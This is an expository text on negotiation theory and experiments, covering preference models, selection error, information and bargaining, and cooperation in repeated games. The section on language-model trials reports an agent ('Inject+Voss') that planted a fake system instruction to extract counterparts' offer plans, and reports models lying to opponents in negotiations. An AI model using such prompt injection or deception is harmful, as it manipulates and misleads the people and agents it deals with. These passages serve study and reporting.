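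An error about how fast the bakery concedes does make a difference. Suppose the bakery has the same preferences but is stubborn, and moves its delivery time by only 15 minutes a round, less than the program expects. Under the ranking in which delivery matters more, each concession gives up more value and so comes closer to the assumed pace. The program therefore raises the probability of that ranking, and after five such concessions gives it 91 per cent, although it is wrong. A larger σ would slow this rise but not reverse it. With that estimate, the program would send the third offer in the table, which it rates the best of the three for the bakery when it is the worst. Hindriks and Tykhonov grant that steady concession isn't always a realistic assumption, but defend it by arguing that negotiators usually have to concede something to reach agreement.

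A simpler method, the *frequency model*, counts what the other party asks for. It typically gives more weight to an issue on which the other party keeps asking for the same thing, and a higher value to the terms requested most often. The bakery has asked for immediate payment every time but has changed its delivery time every time, so payment gets more weight. The method doesn't require a guess about how fast the bakery concedes, so the bakery's stubbornness doesn't distort the estimate. But it assumes that the bakery holds firm on what it cares about most, and a negotiator who knows this can mislead the model by holding firm on something else.

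A program can also have a preference model and make little use of it to find mutual gains. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a successful negotiating program that has a frequency model but chooses most of its offers at random from deals whose utility to itself falls within a narrow band. By default, the centre of the band stays above 99.9 per cent of the maximum until half the time has gone, is still at about 83 per cent when a tenth of the time is left, and falls to 50 per cent at the end. Choosing at random lets the program explore the possible deals and makes its plan harder to detect. In the café's case, though, a random choice among deals worth 60 points to the café would give the bakery an average of 40 points instead of 56.

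ChargingBoul uses its model of the opponent's preferences near the deadline, when it faces an opponent that concedes late. It proposes back the best offer it has received so far if that deal is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. The second condition limits what a stubborn opponent can get, so here the agent uses its estimate mainly to protect itself.

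### Why the best-looking option disappoints

So far the program has compared three offers, but a real search may cover thousands, and searching through many options introduces another error. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate, and an estimate can be high because the option is good or because the agent has overestimated it. The agent therefore tends to choose an option it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

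Suppose there are 100 options, each worth exactly the baseline to the other party. The agent's estimates of the other party's gain have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for any one option averages zero, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5. With 10 options it would be about 1.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. The more options the agent searches, the better the top one looks, even though none is better than the baseline. This is *selection error*, which decision analysts also call the optimiser's curse.

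The case is extreme, since some options are usually better than others. If the true values also vary, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 options has an estimate of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. The search is still useful, because an option picked at random would be worth zero on average. But the agent will expect about twice the value it has found, and it may give up something it values to get the deal.

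An agent can correct for this by *shrinking* each estimate towards the average of all the options. If the true values have a standard deviation of *T* and the errors have a standard deviation of *E*, it should multiply each estimate's distance from the average by *T*²/(*T*² + *E*²). In the last example this multiplier is one half, which reduces 3.5 to the correct 1.8. When all the options are worthless, *T* is zero and so is the corrected estimate. The agent usually won't know *T*, but it can roughly estimate it from the spread of its estimates. If their variance is no larger than errors alone would produce, the agent has no evidence that the options differ.

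Shrinking leaves the order of the estimates unchanged when they are all equally uncertain, but it can change the order when the agent understands some options better than others. Suppose a familiar contract has an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5, and an unusual one has an estimate of 2.5 with an error of 2. With *T* at 1, the familiar contract's estimate shrinks to 1.2 and the unusual one's to 0.5, because the unusual contract had looked better mainly as a result of how little the agent knew about it.

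A cruder safeguard is to ignore any option whose estimated gain falls below a set margin. The right margin depends on how many options the agent has looked at. With 100 worthless options and errors of 1, a margin of 2 still lets at least one through 90 per cent of the time, and a margin of 3 does so about 13 per cent of the time. With only 10 options, a margin of 2 lets at least one through 21 per cent of the time. A large margin also rules out small but real gains, which is a serious loss if most real gains are small.

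An agent that maximises its own payoff also needs a margin, as the candidate did when she was unsure of the recruiter's minimum. If the errors are normally distributed, an offer of exactly the estimated reservation value is rejected half the time. Adding one standard deviation raises the chance of acceptance to 84 per cent, and adding two raises it to 98 per cent.

### Letting the other party choose

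The café's program could have avoided much of this by sending all three offers at once and asking the bakery to pick. All three are worth 60 points to the café. The bakery knows its own preferences and would have chosen the first, even though the program could not tell at the start which offer the bakery would prefer. The choice would also have shown that payment matters more to the bakery than delivery, which is useful if the negotiation continues.

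Multiple simultaneous offers help most when the preference model is good enough to produce a shortlist but too rough to identify the best option. In the earlier example of 100 options, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent is indifferent between the options and proposes only the one with the highest estimate, the other party gains about 1.8 on average. If it proposes the five with the highest estimates, the other party can pick the best of them and gain about 2.3 on average. The gain would be 2.5 if the agent had perfect knowledge, so the four extra offers recover most of what was lost to the errors.

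If the bakery guesses that the café is indifferent between the three packages it sent, it can also work out that an hour's earlier delivery is worth as much to the café as eight more days to pay. It can use this to design a better deal for both, or one that leaves the café with as little as possible. It can't tell from the packages how far below 60 points the café would go.

Even with a single offer, the other party's right to refuse corrects some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose an arrangement already works fairly well, so most changes would make the other party worse off. The true values of 100 possible changes to that party average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The change with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 4.6 on average, but its true value averages about 0.1. Nearly 45 per cent of the time,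 it would harm the other party, who can then refuse it.

An agent that can impose the change will therefore hurt the other party almost as often as it helps, while believing it is being generous. If it has to ask, the other party turns down the harmful changes and accepts the rest, and the average gain rises to about 0.4. Shrinking the estimates could not have achieved this, because it would have lowered the agent's expected gain to 0.1 without identifying the harmful proposals, which the other party can do by refusing them.

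This gives a mutual-gain seeker a strong reason to propose changes instead of making them, and the reason gets stronger as its model gets rougher or its search gets wider. But asking for consent doesn't prevent every mistake. The other party can't accept a good deal that the agent underrated and never proposed. It may also misjudge its own interests or lack a fact that the agent knows. And if there is time for only one more offer, an agent that overestimates how much the other party will like that offer can be refused and lose the whole agreement.

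### Do preference models win tournaments?

Researchers have tested negotiating programs against each other since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). In the standard format, two programs with additive utility functions exchange offers until they agree or time runs out, and each has access only to its own utilities. Modelling the opponent's preferences does not obviously help much in this format.

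The strongest evidence against opponent models is a program called MiCRO, which de Jonge (2022) introduced in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*. MiCRO doesn't try to learn its opponent's preferences. It ranks all possible deals by how good they are for itself and starts by proposing the best. Each time the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its list. If the opponent repeats an earlier offer, MiCRO also repeats one of its own. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the next deal it is ready to propose. On the standard test problems, MiCRO outscored the best entrants from several earlier competitions, and de Jonge argues that those problems are too easy to serve as a benchmark.

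The job example shows how a program can find mutual gains without looking for them. Suppose bonus and vacation each have only two settings, which gives four possible contracts. The candidate's first choice is a 10 per cent bonus with 25 days of vacation, and the second is a 10 per cent bonus with 5 days. The recruiter's first choice is a 2 per cent bonus with 5 days, and the second is also a 10 per cent bonus with 5 days. If both follow MiCRO's procedure, each proposes its first choice and then its second. They therefore reach the logrolled deal, worth 4,000 points to each, although neither knows what the other values.

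Suppose two parties go down their ranked lists of deals at the same speed, have no ties, and settle on the first deal that both have reached. If another deal were better for both, it would be higher on both lists, and they would have reached it earlier. The deal they settle on is therefore on the Pareto frontier. Each party's offers supply the information that a preference model would otherwise have to estimate, so neither party is guessing and there is no selection error.

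MiCRO needs enough time and an opponent that keeps making new offers. With ten issues and five settings for each, there are nearly ten million possible deals, and after 30 offers MiCRO would still be proposing deals close to its own best one. A program with a rough idea of the other side's priorities could skip most of the possible deals. Hindriks and Tykhonov built their model for a similar reason. They expected strategies based only on an agent's own utility to be inefficient in complex negotiations, though they noted that one such strategy had outperformed people in small ones. MiCRO's success suggests that the standard tournament problems are more like the small negotiations. Human negotiators have more use for a model because they exchange few offers and tire of refusing them.

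ChargingBoul's record is harder to interpret. Shymanski reports that it came second in ANAC's main league in 2022 with an average utility of 0.724, only 0.001 behind the winner. After another team fixed a bug in its program, the organisers ran an unofficial tournament, which ChargingBoul won with 0.742. It also came first when the programs' learning mechanisms were switched off. In a test by another agent's developers, it came tenth with 0.62. Learning was evidently not essential to its success, but these results do not isolate the effect of its preference model, and its rank depended on which other agents took part.

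A tournament also rewards some behaviour that would be unwise elsewhere. ChargingBoul makes no special late concession to opponents it classifies as hardliners. Shymanski reasons that a failed negotiation hurts the hardliner more, because such programs need others to give in, while ChargingBoul can make up the loss against other opponents. A café that needs bread tomorrow may have only one bakery to deal with, and then it could not make up the loss elsewhere.

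### Trials with language models

Programs like these exchange offers in a fixed format, while language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences, ask questions and draw on general knowledge of what people want. Researchers at MIT ran the largest test so far, the competition between AI agents mentioned earlier in the discussion of dominance. In February 2025, 278 participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in results came mostly from the instructions. The agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and a job contract.

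MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports a total of more than 180,000 negotiations, in which agents with warm (friendly, empathetic) instructions consistently did better than cold or ruthless ones. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, explains that aggressive agents could get strong terms when they reached a deal, but were more likely to end with no deal. For example, an agent that wins 60 per cent of the available gain when it reaches a deal, but does so in only 60 per cent of its negotiations, averages 36 per cent of the gain, while one that wins 45 per cent and reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations averages about 40 per cent.

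One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it did poorly even at claiming value for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on its own results, the joint total and its counterparts' satisfaction. Its aim was close to an own-payoff maximiser's, so its success is evidence that pleasantly finding out what the other party wants can serve a selfish aim, but it doesn't show that an agent gains by caring about the other party.

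The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned step by step before making offers. It was instructed to consider its goals and walk-away point, how much each issue mattered, and what its counterpart probably wanted. "Inject+Voss" instead sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction to list their opening, intermediate and final offers, and assured them that it would not see the answers. The trick worked often enough to make it one of the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts were among the least satisfied.

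The style of the instructions was associated with the outcomes but may not have caused them. Participants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better ones in other ways. The overall ranking rewarded agents for leaving their counterparts satisfied, which directly favours warmth, although warm agents did better on the other measures too. Jared Curhan, the MIT professor who helped run the competition, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and will keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

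Aggressive bargaining can still work when it leads to refusals. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, several language models and purpose-built Bayesian programs play the same multiplayer bargaining games. The Bayesian programs gained the most, even though they made aggressive proposals that others often rejected. The 216 people and the language models, each playing within their own groups, did about equally well, though the models made more conservative trades. Trading in these games continued over time, so a refusal did not necessarily end the chance of a deal. Aggressive proposals are much riskier when a refusal does end it, as in the MIT competition.

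Language models may also be poor at adjusting to the other party. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four leading language models of 2025 and found that people inferred their opponents' positions and adapted smoothly. The models tended to fix on an extreme of the range of possible agreements, whatever their bargaining power or the context, and more capable models did not bargain any better.

Results with newer models are more favourable. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026, latest version November 2026) compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, with trained students in exercises from business-school negotiation courses. It measured each side's share of the *pie*, the total gain over what the two parties would get without a deal. In 68 negotiations over a single price, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the pie and the students 39.7. In 40 negotiations over a job contract with several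 issues, the students took 53.8 per cent and GPT-5 46.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students had completed a semester's course and received coaching on multi-issue negotiation just before the job-contract exercise.

GPT-5's clear advantage was therefore in bargaining over price. We can't tell from shares alone how well either side searched in the job exercise, because a pair can divide a small total evenly. In negotiations between models, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share, and several lied much more often when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23 per cent in multi-issue negotiations and 50 per cent in price negotiations.

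Zhu and colleagues also tested prompts that had a model infer the other party's preferences, keep track of the negotiation and plan its moves. Weaker and mid-range models improved considerably. The strongest improved much less, perhaps because they already did most of this unprompted. In multi-issue negotiations, the prompts also led some models to make more mistakes in adding up what a deal was worth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in these calculations fell from 80 to 57 per cent and Grok 3 Mini's from 81 to 63 per cent, while GPT-5.2 made no errors with or without the prompts.

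## Does knowing more about the other side's values lead to better agreements?

The café's program had to infer the bakery's preferences from its offers. It could have asked, but the bakery would have had a reason to mislead it, because admitting that it would accept less invites a worse offer. Economists have calculated the losses from such secrecy, and experimenters have tested the effects of removing it. Knowing more about the other side's values often helps people find deals worth making. It also gives them more to argue about when they divide the gain, and in some experiments these arguments cancelled out the benefit.

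### What secrecy costs

Suppose a buyer and a seller bargain over a single object. The buyer knows what it is worth to him and the seller knows what giving it up would cost her, but each has only a probability estimate of the other's number. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no procedure can ensure that the two trade whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, unless an outsider subsidises them. This covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and any other procedure, under these assumptions:

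- The two numbers are independent, so neither party's own number is a clue to the other's.
- Each party cares only about its expected payoff, which is the value of the object plus or minus money.
- Either party can refuse to take part after learning its own number.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- The possible values and costs overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

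The overlap is essential, because if everyone knows that the owner of the bicycle will always accept $250 and the buyer will always pay it, a fixed price of $250 produces every worthwhile trade. The assumption about money matters too. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) assumed instead that people will pay more for the object when they are richer. They showed that efficient trade is then possible if the parties' utility functions do not respond too strongly to their private information.

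To see why the theorem holds, suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Trade is worthwhile half the time, and the gain averages 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero. Now suppose some procedure produced every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value *v* would trade with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. If he instead acted like a buyer with a slightly lower value, he would get what that buyer gets, plus the difference between their values whenever he traded. To give him no reason to do this, the procedure must let his expected payoff rise with *v* at a rate equal to his probability of trading. Adding this up from zero gives him at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also get at least 1/6 on average. Inducing both to behave honestly therefore requires average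 payoffs totalling at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so someone else would have to pay the difference.

The parties can make the sums balance by giving up the least valuable trades. If they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least *t*, the average gain they create is

(1 − *t*)²(1 + 2*t*)/6,

and the average payoff they must receive to behave honestly is

(1 − *t*)³/3.

The two are equal when *t* is 1/4, at 9/64. No procedure does better in this example. The parties capture about 84 per cent of the possible gains (9/64 out of 1/6). They miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the least to gain.

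In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure in which each party writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* writes 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the object is worth 0.80 to the buyer and 0.65 to the seller, the buyer writes about 0.62 and the seller writes about 0.68. They don't trade, although any price between 0.65 and 0.80 would have been better for both.

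More knowledge would prevent this loss, but it might not benefit both sides. Suppose the buyer makes the only offer. If he knows only the range of possible costs, his best offer is half his value. On average he then gets 50 per cent of the possible gains, the seller gets 25 per cent, and the rest is lost. If he also knows her cost, he offers exactly that, and they make every worthwhile trade, but he gets all the gains. The seller is therefore right to hide her cost, even though doing so reduces the total gains.

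If two people both wrote down their true numbers, they would also make every worthwhile trade and share the gains equally on average. But a buyer who knows that the seller is honest does best by writing down two thirds of his value. This raises his share of the possible gains from 50 to 67 per cent and reduces hers to 22 per cent, while the other 11 per cent is lost. A mutual-gain seeker who also wants a good price faces the same temptation, because every trade that still goes through leaves both people better off than no trade.

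### Bundling when the total gain is known

Negotiating over several items at once can remove the problem. In 2020, the economist Matthew Jackson and several co-authors proved that the parties agree immediately and capture the whole gain in every equilibrium if two conditions hold. Both parties must know the total gain from trading everything worth trading, though they needn't know which items those are, and they must be able to make offers on any combination of items (*bundling*). If they can make offers only on single items, they lose part of the gain in every equilibrium.

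Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, illustrate this with three items, each worth 0.5 to the buyer. Parting with A, B and C would cost the seller 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4. Trading A and C creates a gain of 0.1 each, and B should stay where it is. The buyer doesn't know the seller's costs, but he knows that the total gain is 0.2. He makes one final set of offers, and sets each price 0.2 below what the package is worth to him:

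| Package | Worth to buyer | Price offered | Cost to seller | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |

The seller loses money on every package except A and C together, and the buyer can make that one worth accepting by adding a tiny amount to each price. He makes the same profit on every package, so the rest of the gain goes to the seller, and she picks the package with the largest total gain. Sending the bakery all three offers at once, as the café could have done, works for the same reason.

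Because the buyer knows the total, he knows how much profit he can demand. If he asked for 0.3, the seller would refuse everything. If he asked for 0.1, they would still trade A and C and would share the gain equally. He takes the whole gain in the example only because nobody else makes an offer. When the parties alternate offers, they divide the gain as they do in Rubinstein's model, where each knows everything about the other.

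If the buyer doesn't know the total, his best offer for a single item is 0.25, which the seller refuses. Bundling still helps a little, because his best offer for any pair, about 0.67, would succeed if A and C cost the seller 0.3 each, though it is too low here. If he knows the total but can't bundle, he has to pay 0.5 for each item to be sure of every worthwhile trade. That leaves him no profit, so he will offer less and risk losing some trades.

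People can know the total without knowing its parts. Bochet and colleagues give the example of a dean who wants to hire a professor. Both may know roughly how much the appointment is worth overall, but the dean doesn't know how much the professor minds teaching, and the professor doesn't know which terms the dean can concede.

The total also becomes easier to predict as the number of independent items grows. If all values and costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the total gain is about 82 per cent of its average with three items and 14 per cent with a hundred. A hundred items can form more than a million trillion trillion packages, but the buyer doesn't have to price each one. He can quote his true value for every item and deduct one fixed fee from the bill. The fee is his profit, and the seller again has a reason to choose the best package. (This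 assumes that items are worth the same together as apart, which isn't true of a left and a right shoe.)

### What more information did in the laboratory

Bochet and colleagues tested these predictions at the University of Valencia with 510 people in the main experiment. Buyers and sellers met anonymously through computers and bargained over three items, with each value and cost drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 33. They could make, accept or reject offers at any time but could not chat. After the first minute, the negotiation had a 4 per cent chance of breaking down every ten seconds. Each person played ten rounds with changing partners and earned real money.

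Some pairs knew only their own numbers, some also knew the total gain available, and some knew everything. In each condition, some groups could bundle items and others could make offers only on single items. The table shows the percentage of worthwhile items that the pairs traded. The top and bottom rows combine the groups with and without bundling, which did about equally well there.

| What the pair knew | Items with a gain of 8 or less | Items with a gain above 15 | All worthwhile items |
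|---|---|---|---|
| Own numbers only | 57% | 91% | 76% |
| Total gain, with bundling | 72% | 85% | 79% |
| Everything | 81% | 79% | 82% |

For small gains, the theory predicted the direction of these results well. Pairs who knew the total and could bundle items agreed significantly more often than pairs with private information, and the remaining gap between them and pairs with full information was not statistically significant. Pairs who knew the total but could not bundle traded only 54 per cent of the small-gain items. As expected, bundling helped only in negotiations where more than one item was worth trading.

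The levels of trade were further from the theory. When each side knows only its own numbers, the best procedure for self-interested bargainers would leave all the small-gain items untraded, because a gain of 8 is about a quarter of 33. These pairs traded more than half of those items, which suggests that people take less advantage of their secrets than the theory assumes.

For large gains, more information made agreement less likely. The agreement rate fell from 91 to 79 per cent under full information, which is clearly significant, and to 85 per cent when pairs knew the total and could bundle, which is just significant. Large-gain items contribute most of the value, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Pairs captured between 75 and 82 per cent of the possible gains in all six treatments, with no significant differences between treatments.

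This is less surprising than it looks, because self-interested bargainers who trade items one at a time and know only their own values can in theory capture at most about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Full information could therefore add only about 16 percentage points. The pairs without information about each other's values came close to their limit. The fully informed pairs could have captured all the gains, but they lost about a fifth through disagreements that private information cannot explain.

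Bochet and colleagues attribute these disagreements to brinkmanship, holding out for better terms at the risk of a breakdown. After the bargaining, they had each person choose between gambles and propose a division of €5. When bargainers knew the total gain or everything, those who took more risks or proposed to keep more than half of the €5 reached fewer agreements. Neither trait mattered much when they knew only their own numbers. The researchers didn't control these traits, so the results show only a correlation. But it makes sense that knowing the size of the gain would matter, because a buyer who has no idea what the seller is earning can't easily tell that he is getting less than half.

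*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* gives similar evidence from an experiment in which buyers made offers to sellers. When sellers didn't know what the object was worth to the buyer, buyers who valued it highly made low offers, as if they valued it little, and sellers accepted them. Sellers were also more willing to accept an unfair split if the buyer couldn't have known it was unfair. Agreement was therefore easier when people knew less, partly because they couldn't tell who was getting a bad deal.

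The bargainers in Valencia also bundled less skilfully than the buyer in the example. They usually began with single items and turned to packages later. Once they had traded one item, they no longer knew the total gain from the rest. They demanded more profit on larger packages. Pairs who knew the total gain demanded, on average, about 52 per cent of it in offers on one item, 61 per cent in offers on two and 78 per cent in offers on all three. These demands made the large packages look worse to the other side than they were. Demanding the same profit on every package would have encouraged the other side to choose the best one.

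Meeting halfway worked well. An offer midway between a bargainer's own last offer and the other side's had about four times the odds of acceptance, even after adjusting for how much it demanded. Bargainers can follow this convention without knowing each other's values, but it doesn't guarantee an equal split because the midpoint depends on how extreme the opening offers were.

### When knowledge only changes the division

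In Valencia, information could reveal trades that the parties would otherwise have missed. An earlier series of experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues offered no such trades, so the results isolate the effect of information on how people divide a gain.

Two people bargained by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. If they didn't agree by the deadline, both got nothing. Since each could win only one prize, anyone who preferred a better chance of winning wanted more tickets. Under Nash's rule, each should get 50 tickets whatever the prizes are, because changing a prize only changes the arbitrary scale of that person's utility.

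Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a game from their 1979 experiment in which two people bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. One person's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. When each knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. When both knew both prizes, the person with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average, fewer than the 75 needed to equalise their expected winnings. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that agreements in games where both people knew both prizes tended to cluster around two points, equal tickets and equal expected winnings.

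A further experiment suggests that this was about fairness, not just about having more facts to bargain with. Roth and his colleagues stated the prizes in chips, which each person could later exchange for money at a private rate. Learning how many chips the other person could win had little effect on the division, although people could use it to make the same arguments as they could with the prize in dollars. People evidently thought that a difference in money, but not in chips, justified an unequal division of the tickets.

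Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied who knew what. One person had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. In half the conditions, both were also told who knew which prizes, and this was *common knowledge*, meaning that each knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the other half, people were told only that the other person might or might not know their prize. The Stanford lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage of negotiations that ended without agreement:

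| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

The division depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. If he didn't know the other player's prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. If he did know it, a second cluster appeared at 80 tickets for him and 20 for the other player, which equalises their expected winnings. According to Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, the average division shifted more than halfway from equal tickets to equal expected winnings.

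The $20 players seem to have understood this. When it was common knowledge that only they knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own, according to Crawford. Many $5 players complained that they suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for half the tickets.

Disagreement was most common when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player could tell what the other knew. Roth suggests this was because a $20 player might sincerely doubt the other's truthful claim to have a prize of only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether this doubt was genuine or a tactic.

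In the conditions without common knowledge, Roth found that the extra disagreements cancelled out the $5 players' better terms, so knowing both prizes did not raise their overall payoff. For example, a player who gets half the tickets and fails to agree 8 per cent of the time averages 46 tickets. If he fails a third of the time, he needs about 69 tickets in each agreement to do as well. The other player then averages only about 21 tickets instead of 46, so knowledge can make one party worse off without helping the other.

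People's expectations can influence the division even when everyone knows both prizes. In *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982), some players first played 15 games against computers that they believed were people. Some groups experienced equal divisions, while others experienced divisions that gave about 80 per cent of the tickets to the player with the smaller prize. Members of each group then played each other, and could see how their opponents had fared in recent games. The groups' different expectations led to different payoffs. Knowing the other party's values perfectly would not have been enough to predict these agreements, because they also depended on what each person expected the other to accept.

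### Asking what the other side wants

In Roth's games, the players could only divide a fixed number of tickets. People often assume they are in such a game when they aren't. The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie reported in 1990 that most negotiators began with this assumption, now called the *fixed-pie belief*, and that those who corrected it early tended to do better.

The belief is hard to correct by ordinary haggling. Suppose a recruiter and a candidate both want her to work in San Francisco, but each assumes the other wants somewhere else. The recruiter may hide his preference so he can present San Francisco as a concession. If the candidate asks for it, he may suspect a trick or demand something in return. They can end up with a city that neither wants. A preference model that assigns zero probability to shared interests has the same weakness, because no offer can raise that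 probability.

A direct remedy is to think about what the other side wants. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) called this *perspective taking* and compared it with *empathy*, or thinking about what the other side feels, among business students in negotiation courses.

Two of the three studies used the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was below the seller's minimum, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed people to manage the station. They could agree on a lower price if the buyer also promised the seller a job. To find this deal, they had to learn the reasons behind each other's demands.

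In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs succeeded. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, though the result was only just significant. Pairs who scored higher on empathy were somewhat less likely to succeed, but not significantly so. Neither finding is strong evidence, because the analysis used eight characteristics to explain the results of only 35 pairs.

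The second study was an experiment with 76 pairs. Before negotiating, some buyers were told to try to understand what the seller was thinking and what her interests were. Others were told to try to understand what she was feeling, and the rest were told to focus on their own role.

| Buyer's instructions | Pairs that reached a deal | Seller's satisfaction with her treatment, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
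| Consider the seller's thinking | 76% | 5.7 |
| Consider the seller's feelings | 54% | 6.3 |
| Concentrate on own role | 39% | 5.0 |

Buyers who considered the seller's thinking made significantly more deals than buyers who concentrated on their own role. Buyers who considered the seller's feelings did not differ significantly from either group. The experiment therefore didn't establish that considering the seller's thinking works better than considering their feelings, though the difference was in that direction. With only about 25 pairs in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate advantage. All the differences in satisfaction were significant. Sellers were happiest with buyers who had considered their feelings, which could matter if the two expect to deal with each other again.

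The third study used the full version of the recruitment exercise from earlier, in which logrolling and shared interests can raise the joint total to 13,200 points. This time the recruiters got the special instructions. The average results were:

| Recruiter's instructions | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points | Pairs reaching the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the candidate's thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |
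| Consider the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Concentrate on own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |

Even the control group scored well above the 4,800 joint points that come from splitting every issue down the middle, so these students had not treated the whole negotiation as a fixed pie. Perspective taking raised the joint total by a significant 1,189 points over the control group. Empathy raised it by 750 points, but neither that gain nor the difference between empathy and perspective taking was significant. The percentage reaching the maximum did not differ significantly across the three groups, although it was significantly higher for perspective takers than for the other two groups combined.

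The individual results are the most relevant to choosing between the two policies. Compared with the control group, recruiters who considered the candidate's thinking gained 705 points and their candidates gained 484, while recruiters who considered the candidate's feelings lost 423 points and their candidates gained 1,173. Galinsky and colleagues conclude that it is better to understand what an opponent is thinking than to empathise with them.

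The evidence for the second half of that advice is weak, because the empathic recruiters' loss was not significant. The perspective takers' own gain was significant, but only in an analysis that held the candidate's points constant. That analysis compares recruiters whose candidates did equally well, so a recruiter can score higher just by helping to enlarge the total. Individual scores varied so much that the raw difference of 705 points is only about as large as its standard error. The study is therefore better evidence that understanding the other side's interests increases the joint gain than that it benefits the person who makes the effort.

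## When no agreement can be enforced, does repeated interaction make cooperation pay?

If the recruiter stops paying the agreed bonus, the candidate can sue him. Bill and Rose have no such protection when each decides alone whether to hand over a cap. If they meet only once and each maximises their own payoff, both keep their caps, even though each knows the other wants the swap too. Understanding each other's preferences better would not change this, because the obstacle is their incentives.

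Meeting again can change them, because each player can then make their future behaviour depend on what the other does now.

### How much the future has to matter

With the usual payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the players repeat the game with no fixed end and both use *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. As in Rubinstein's model, a payoff one round later is worth only *d* times as much as the same payoff now. If the players don't mind waiting, *d* can instead be the probability of another round.

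A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. When *d* is 1/2, the later losses are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to exactly 2. If *d* is the chance of another round, a value of 1/2 means the relationship lasts only two rounds on average.

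The threat is credible because once both players expect defection, neither can gain by cooperating alone. An own-payoff maximiser will therefore cooperate with a grim-trigger partner if *d* is high enough. Knowing the partner's payoffs helps an agent judge whether its own threat will work. If mutual defection were worth 2 to the partner instead of 1, the partner would lose less if cooperation ended, and *d* would have to be at least 2/3 for the threat to work.

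Players also need more patience to sustain cooperation when the threatened punishment is milder. *Tit for Tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player can defect against it once, accept one round of punishment and then return to cooperation, which gives payoffs of 5 and 0 over the two rounds instead of 3 and 3. This is unprofitable only if 3 + 3*d* is at least 5, so *d* must be at least 2/3.

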